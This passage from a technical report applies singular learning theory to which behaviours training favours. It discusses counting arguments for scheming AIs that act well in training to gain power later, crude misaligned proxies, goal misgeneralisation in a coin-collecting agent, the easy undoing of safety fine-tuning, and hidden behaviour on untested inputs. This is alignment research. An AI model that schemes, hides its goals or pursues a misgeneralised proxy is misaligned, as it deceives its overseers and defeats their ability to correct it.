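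Noise may matter less for large networks. Corlouer and colleagues cite experiments that trained image networks and transformers on new examples at every step. Networks whose training switched from high to low noise ended at the same solution as networks trained with low noise throughout.

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to correct the posterior to account for which regions SGD can reach. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material. λ describes the size of the pores, and a second number, the spectral dimension, describes how much of that space SGD explores. Large low-loss regions slow SGD down, much as a large neutral network with few exits can hold a population for a long time. They predict that SGD's local steady state is the posterior rescaled according to how accessible each region is.

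They tested this by training many small networks on a simple classification task. The SGD solutions clustered at low values of λ, but SGD favoured one group of solutions more than an approximate posterior did. After the correction, the two distributions almost agreed. This is weaker support than it appears, because the correction includes a length scale that they chose by comparing the theory with SGD's results. The theory also assumes that training reaches an approximate steady state, whereas Schaper and Louis's searches for rare RNA folds did not reach one.

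### The staircase in deep linear networks

Deep linear networks may be the best place to connect λ with gradient training, because their learning curves have exact formulas. The target matrix is a sum of simple patterns, or modes, each with a strength s called its singular value. In a two-layer network with suitable starting weights, the learned strength a of each mode follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

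If every mode starts at a = 0.001, a mode with s = 10 is half learned at time 0.46 and one with s = 1 at time 3.45. The network therefore learns the strongest modes first, and the loss falls in steps. Between steps, the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero and the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Corlouer and colleagues found that SGD's noise delays the steps but does not change their order. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) reports that the noise affects training most as the network passes each saddle.

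Levine poses the open problem of whether some version of λ rises each time the loss falls on this staircase, as it seemed to in the toy model of superposition. If it does, the network becomes less degenerate at every step. The first difficulty is defining λ at a saddle, because many nearby settings have a lower loss than the saddle itself, so the low-loss volume does not shrink to zero with the tolerance ε. Levine suggests counting only the settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and using the exponent with which their volume shrinks.

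A short calculation, which is not in Levine's paper, suggests that this candidate will not produce a rising staircase. Suppose a network has one input, one output and two weights, a and b, whose product should equal s. Training starts near the saddle at a = b = 0, where the change in loss from the saddle is roughly proportional to ab. The area where |ab| is at most ε shrinks like ε log(1/ε), so the exponent there is 1. At the solution, ab = s, the exponent is 1/2, so it falls as the loss falls.

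Larger networks have a related problem. If the loss near a saddle is higher than the saddle's loss in some places and lower in others, the points with exactly the saddle's loss include a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space, so the exponent cannot exceed 1. For a target matrix with 100 rows, 100 columns and 100 modes, the exponent would be at most 1 at every plateau and jump to 5,000 at the solution.

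A measure that excludes the downhill directions might work better. If a two-layer network can represent only k modes of a 100-by-100 matrix, the λ of a typical solution is ½k(200 − k). This gives 99.5 for one mode, 198 for two and 295.5 for three, and Lakkapragada's estimates for such networks followed a similar curve. But these values describe separate networks, each at its own minimum. Solving Levine's problem requires a measure that applies to every plateau of a single network.

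## Which learned behaviours does this suggest training favours?

An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what the people it works for want. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an online essay, summarises and criticises a common argument for expecting misalignment. The argument is that a superintelligent AI could have any of a vast range of goals, very few of which are compatible with human survival, so it will probably end up with an unfriendly goal unless training selects strongly for friendly ones.

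### Counting goals and weighting them

The essay objects that "random" has no meaning until someone specifies how to sample. Its example is Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's two endpoints are random points on the circle, 1/2 if the chord crosses a random radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is a random point in the disc. The answers differ because each method samples uniformly over a different quantity.

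In the simulations of self-assembling tiles, only about one in 770,000 possible shapes is in one of the two most symmetrical classes. But these shapes made up about 30% of those that took over evolving populations, because they have large neutral sets, meaning that a great many genomes produce them.

A count of possible goals needs the same correction. If p(g) is the chance that training produces goal g, the chance of getting some goal in a set G is

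P(G) = Σ p(g), summed over every g in G.

Suppose unwanted goals outnumber wanted ones by a million to one, but training produces each wanted goal ten million times as often as each unwanted one. Training then gives a wanted goal about 91% of the time. If training instead favoured unwanted goals, a wanted goal would be even less likely than the count suggests. So the count matters only in combination with p(g), the probability that training produces a particular goal g, which depends on how well the goal fits the training data, how much parameter space it occupies and how easily training can reach it.

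In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges likens counting arguments to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare among possible proteins for evolution to have found them. This is a fair criticism of arguments that only count possibilities. However, biologists know that selection favours working proteins, whereas the dispute about AI is over whether training favours the goals people want.

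In the discussion under the 2026 essay, one defender of counting proposed a better sample space: every possible setting of the weights in an enormous language model. The defender argued that some settings would produce a superintelligence, but only a tiny fraction of those would be friendly. This is closer to phenotype frequency because it counts parameter settings instead of goals. A reply pointed out that most DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would probably give it no legs, yet evolution readily produces intelligent animals with legs. Training data also provide information about what people want, so the relevant number is the share of friendly settings among those that fit the data. Nobody has measured that share for a large model.

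### The counting argument for scheming

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a more specific worry, that training will produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. In the strict version of the counting argument, a model that is not scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because performing well in training would serve nearly all of them. On this argument, there are more possible schemers, so training should produce one, other things being equal.

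Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version of the counting argument, which does not set probabilities in proportion to a count. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. The argument applies to models that pursue goals and understand their own situation, and it rests on the assumption that scheming would help with a wide variety of goals.

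Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. With 100 million possible input pairs and 19,999 possible sums, there are about 10^430,100,828 possible functions. Nearly all the functions that fit the 992 examples give wrong answers to other problems. One picked uniformly at random from these would get about 0.005% of new problems right, but real networks do far better.

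They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that every outcome should get equal probability when there is no evidence. They reject the hazy version for the same reason and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

One answer, in the comments on their post, is that the overfitting count uses the wrong space because it gives every function equal weight. In the sampling experiments on small networks, simple functions often had far more parameter settings than complex ones. A count weighted by parameter settings need not predict overfitting, so the failure of the cruder count does not refute the weighted one. Elsewhere, Belrose accepts a related notion of simplicity, based on the probability that randomly chosen starting weights compute a given function. Both sides therefore have reason to care about the same quantity, but they disagree about whether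 it favours schemers.

Overfitting may also be a poor guide to scheming. A network that had memorised its examples would fail on new addition problems, so good results on them rule out simple memorisation. They don't rule out scheming, because a schemer would also solve the problems correctly as long as this served its goal.

Steven Byrnes, another commenter, argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. Specifying a design only as far as "the goal is", and leaving the rest to chance, takes less information than specifying "the goal is helpfulness". It also allows more variants, just as free sites in a genetic sequence enlarge a neutral set.

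The argument works only if the rest of the network can pursue whatever goal is filled in. Belrose and Pope doubt this, because a mechanism that can serve any goal has to keep information useless for the present one. Suppose leaving the goal open frees 10 parameters, but the general-purpose mechanism requires 100 more parameters to be set precisely than a specialised one does. The first change lowers λ by 5 and the second raises it by 50, so the specialised design has far more posterior weight if both fit equally well. If the two numbers were reversed, the open design would have far more. Byrnes also accepts that deception takes extra computation, though he thinks this may matter very little in a highly capable system.

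In a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, Murfet said both sides were partly right. He thought researchers did not understand which solutions SGD favours, so worrying arguments about simplicity justified experiments but not confident conclusions.

### A rule and its exception

Suppose, in an example calculated for this report, that a network can learn either of two rules. Rule A fixes 40 directions in parameter space. Rule B adds an exception that requires precise values for four more parameters, so it fixes 44. If the loss is quadratic in each fixed direction, λ is 20 for A and 22 for B.

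Suppose first that the two rules have equal training loss. B's extra parameters still have to be precise, since a small error would make the exception apply to ordinary examples. The odds then favour A by n² to one, or a million to one with 1,000 examples and 100 million to one with 10,000.

Now suppose the exception does matter in training, and A's loss is higher by 0.01 nats per example. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms.) The odds in favour of A become n² exp(−0.01n).

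| Training examples | Posterior odds |
|---|---|
| 200 | 5,400 to 1 for A |
| 500 | 1,700 to 1 for A |
| 1,000 | 45 to 1 for A |
| 1,460 | about even |
| 2,000 | 120 to 1 for B |
| 5,000 | 200 trillion to 1 for B |

The calculation assumes that the two regions' volumes have the same constant factor. If A's constant were 1,000 times larger, B would overtake A at about 2,230 examples instead of 1,460.

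The average difference of 0.01 nats could come from an exception that applies to one example in 100 and raises A's loss by one nat each time. B then overtakes A after about 15 such cases. If the exception applies to only one example in 10,000, B needs about 250,000 examples, of which about 25 involve the exception. A rarer exception therefore takes much more data to learn, but only slightly more relevant cases. Deliberately adding a few dozen of those cases could have the same effect as collecting a much larger dataset.

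### Simple proxies and contrived goals

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply the same trade-off to alignment in *You Are What You Eat*. With limited data, the posterior can put more probability on a simple, misaligned solution than on a complex, aligned one, even if the aligned one fits the data better. They expect this to matter because human values involve many special rules, edge cases and fine moral distinctions. A crude rule that complies on most training inputs may need far fewer precisely set parameters.

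They conclude that a model can learn a simplified version of the right behaviour even when the training data specifies that behaviour perfectly. Compressing a model to run on a phone or a robot could make this worse, since compression tends to give up some accuracy for lower complexity.

The formula also suggests that crude proxies should do best where there are few examples of the intended behaviour, as could happen when developers fine-tune a language model on a comparatively small dataset to make it behave well. The simpler solution stays favoured while its extra loss per example is below Δλ log n / n. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 100 in λ, this limit is about 0.09 nats. With a trillion examples and a difference of a million, it is about 0.00003 nats. However, fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned a great deal, so a calculation that starts from a broad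 prior is only a rough guide.

As evidence that SGD can behave this way, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment on small transformers learning linear regression. Training first approached a solution with a lower estimated λ and later moved to one with a higher λ, much as the posterior would if the dataset were growing. But in that experiment the simpler solution generalised and the more complex one memorised, so the bias towards low λ favoured the better behaviour.

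This fits a more hopeful reading of the theory, in which degeneracy makes contrived goals less likely to be learned. A scheming model has to do its assigned task, keep track of a separate goal and work out when to hide that goal. If this requires extra parameters with precise values, a model that only does the task has a lower λ and more posterior weight.

Belrose and Pope give two further reasons to doubt that training favours schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, but a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it could succeed. Deep networks also behave like collections of shallower ones, which makes long chains of reasoning hard to implement. This second reason has weakened since 2024 because current models can reason step by step in long passages of text.

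The hopeful and worried readings can both be correct, because they concern different alternatives to the intended behaviour. An elaborate hidden goal may be more complex than the intended behaviour, in which case a bias towards low λ would make it less likely. A crude proxy may be simpler, and the same bias would then make it more likely.

On either reading, λ does not measure how complicated a goal sounds, because error correction can lower it. Murfet made this point about Turing machines in *Simple versus Short* (2024) and later, in the AXRP interview, drew a parallel with backup heads in language models, which take over when another component stops working. If networks favour this kind of redundancy, an elaborate mechanism with many backups could have a lower λ than a compact but fragile one.

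### Behaviour that the training data do not test

The learning coefficient describes how the loss on the training distribution responds to changes in the parameters. A parameter that matters only for inputs outside that distribution doesn't affect this loss, so it counts as free.

Suppose the exception in rule B applies only to inputs that never occur in training, and its four extra parameters affect nothing else. The data then can't constrain those parameters, so rules A and B belong to the same low-loss region, with λ = 20, and A loses its advantage of n². If the exception works only when each of the four parameters is within a particular tenth of its range, B has one ten-thousandth of the region's weight, no matter how large the dataset is.

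Hidden behaviour raises λ only if the mechanism behind it affects what the network does in training. If a schemer reasons about its trainers before every answer, that reasoning would probably raise λ, but a response to a signal that never appears in training might not. Such a response could still be improbable if few parameter settings produce it, but more training data of the same kind would not make it less likely.

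Neutral sets have the same limitation. Genotypes that produce the same phenotype in one environment can produce different phenotypes in another. Biologists call these hidden genetic differences cryptic genetic variation. The size of a neutral set in the first environment does not show how its members would differ in the second.

Levine argues that this matters for safety because a test on new examples from the training distribution cannot distinguish two mechanisms that differ only outside it. Levine writes that nothing in the theory implies that the selected solution is the intended one rather than a shortcut that imitates it in training and fails elsewhere. Whether a low λ favours mechanisms that are robust and easy to interpret is an open question.

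Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, also says that the established theory applies only to new data from the same source as the training data. He proposes to extend it by calculating how a network's expected behaviour responds to a small change in the data. The first-order term is the susceptibility, which researchers can estimate by sampling parameters near those of a trained network. Hoogland hopes that higher-order terms might be enough for larger changes, but this is untested. A new situation may also involve parameters that the training data did not constrain at all.

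In the AXRP interview, Murfet suggested that patterns which explain much of the data, such as arithmetic or planning, may become more deeply established in a network than the behaviour that developers add through alignment training. When the data change, the alignment behaviour might fail first, leaving a system that is still capable but no longer aligned. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite evidence that people can easily undo safety fine-tuning. This fits Murfet's suggestion, but it does not show that λ measures how deeply a network has learned something.

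### The agent that moved right

Levine's standard example of this kind of failure is an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to move right. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still moved right instead of going to the coin. It was still good at getting through the level but had learned the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

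"Move right" and "go to the coin" lead to the same actions whenever the coin is at the right-hand end, so the training data could not distinguish them. Moving right does not require the agent to recognise the coin, so it probably needs fewer parameters to have precise values. That would give "move right" a lower λ and explain the result, but Levine does not report λ for either policy. The order in which SGD learns features could also explain the result.

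A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post noted that placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. This agrees with the calculation for rules A and B, in which a few relevant cases are enough to reverse the odds. The commenter also argued that many bizarre policies would have matched the added episodes without seeking the coin in other situations, yet training found the intended policy.

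Another commenter was unconvinced, arguing that most solutions with low loss and high prior probability would still fail to generalise as people want. The coin game does not settle this, because its designers knew which two rules they needed to distinguish. Developers of a more general system may not know which proxy it has learned, or which examples would expose it.

Levine poses a simplified version as an open problem. A two-layer network learns to imitate perfect play in a one-dimensional game, and the coin's position is random in a fraction ε of the training episodes. The problem is to calculate the probability that the trained network follows the proxy when the two policies disagree. The answer is known for linear policies, where it depends on how the input represents the game, not on the random starting weights. It is unknown for networks of finite width at every ε, including zero,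 even with only two neurons.

### Choosing data to favour one algorithm

If the data affect each solution's λ, developers might be able to influence which solution training finds without using examples on which the solutions disagree. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested this on small transformers that decide whether a string of brackets is properly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested.

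Two rules gave the right answer on every training example. Nested checks that the brackets match in order, while Equal-Count checks only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. Nested rejects the strings omitted from training and Equal-Count accepts them, so a network's accuracy on these strings shows which rule it has learned. Accuracy is close to 1 for Nested and close to 0 for Equal-Count.

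Wang and Murfet estimated how giving each training example more weight would change λ in 30 trained networks. They then looked for examples that affected the two rules differently and generated more like them. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one kind, and closing brackets tend to outnumber opening ones partway through the string. Both rules reject both kinds of string, so the new examples do not directly distinguish between the rules.

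| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings, 100 networks |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings added | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings added | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" strings raised the estimated λ of networks that used Nested and hardly changed it for those that used Equal-Count. All 100 networks trained on the dataset with these strings learned Equal-Count. Wang and Murfet designed the "almost equal" strings to move training towards Nested by raising λ for Equal-Count. Training did move towards Nested, but the estimated λ fell for both rules, and much more for Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for their method, which assumes small changes.

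In both cases, training moved towards the rule whose λ had fallen relative to the other's. This is some of the most direct evidence that λ can help predict which of two equally accurate algorithms SGD will learn. It does not show that SGD follows the posterior odds, because a difference of 1 in λ would give odds of about n to one, yet training on the original data regularly produced both rules.

The method also requires trained networks that use each rule, and a test that tells them apart. In the bracket task, both were available before the intervention. A developer who wanted to prevent scheming would first need examples of schemers, or at least of networks that behave like them.

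### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning gives an agent's actions numerical rewards and makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The free energy formula assumes that examples are drawn independently from a fixed source, but an agent's actions affect which situations it meets. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues regard this as a further challenge for any theory that links data to behaviour.

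An agent that always turns left at a fork collects no data about the path on the right, so the parameters that control its behaviour there can vary without affecting the reward. If it later began to turn right, some of those parameters would affect the reward, and its λ could rise. The degeneracy of a solution therefore depends partly on what the agent explores. Similarly, the phenotypes that mutation can next produce in a population depend on the genotypes already present.

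Reinforcement learning on language models also starts from a trained model, which makes the share of all possible minds less relevant. Belrose and Pope note that when developers penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, the process resembles Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. At the optimum, the probability of a response is proportional to

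(original probability) × exp(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a response has an original probability of 0.1% and earns a reward 1 higher than every alternative. With β = 0.1, its final probability is about 96%. Two responses with equal reward keep their original ratio.

This prior is over responses, not parameters, so λ does not appear in the formula. λ could still affect which internal mechanism produces the responses, and so how the model behaves in new situations.

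Mistakes in the reward are a separate problem from the one in the coin game, where the proxy and the intended goal did equally well in training. If a reward function scores an unwanted behaviour higher than the intended one, the unwanted behaviour fits the training signal better, and more training of the same kind strengthens it. A preference for low λ could delay this if the unwanted behaviour were complex, but by the free energy formula a fixed advantage in fit eventually outweighs that preference.

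In the AXRP interview, Murfet raised another possibility, which he called speculation. If networks share the bias towards error correction that he and Troiani derived for Turing machines, agents trained by reinforcement learning might favour strategies that still work when their weights are slightly wrong. One such strategy would be to make the environment safe for the agent's mistakes.
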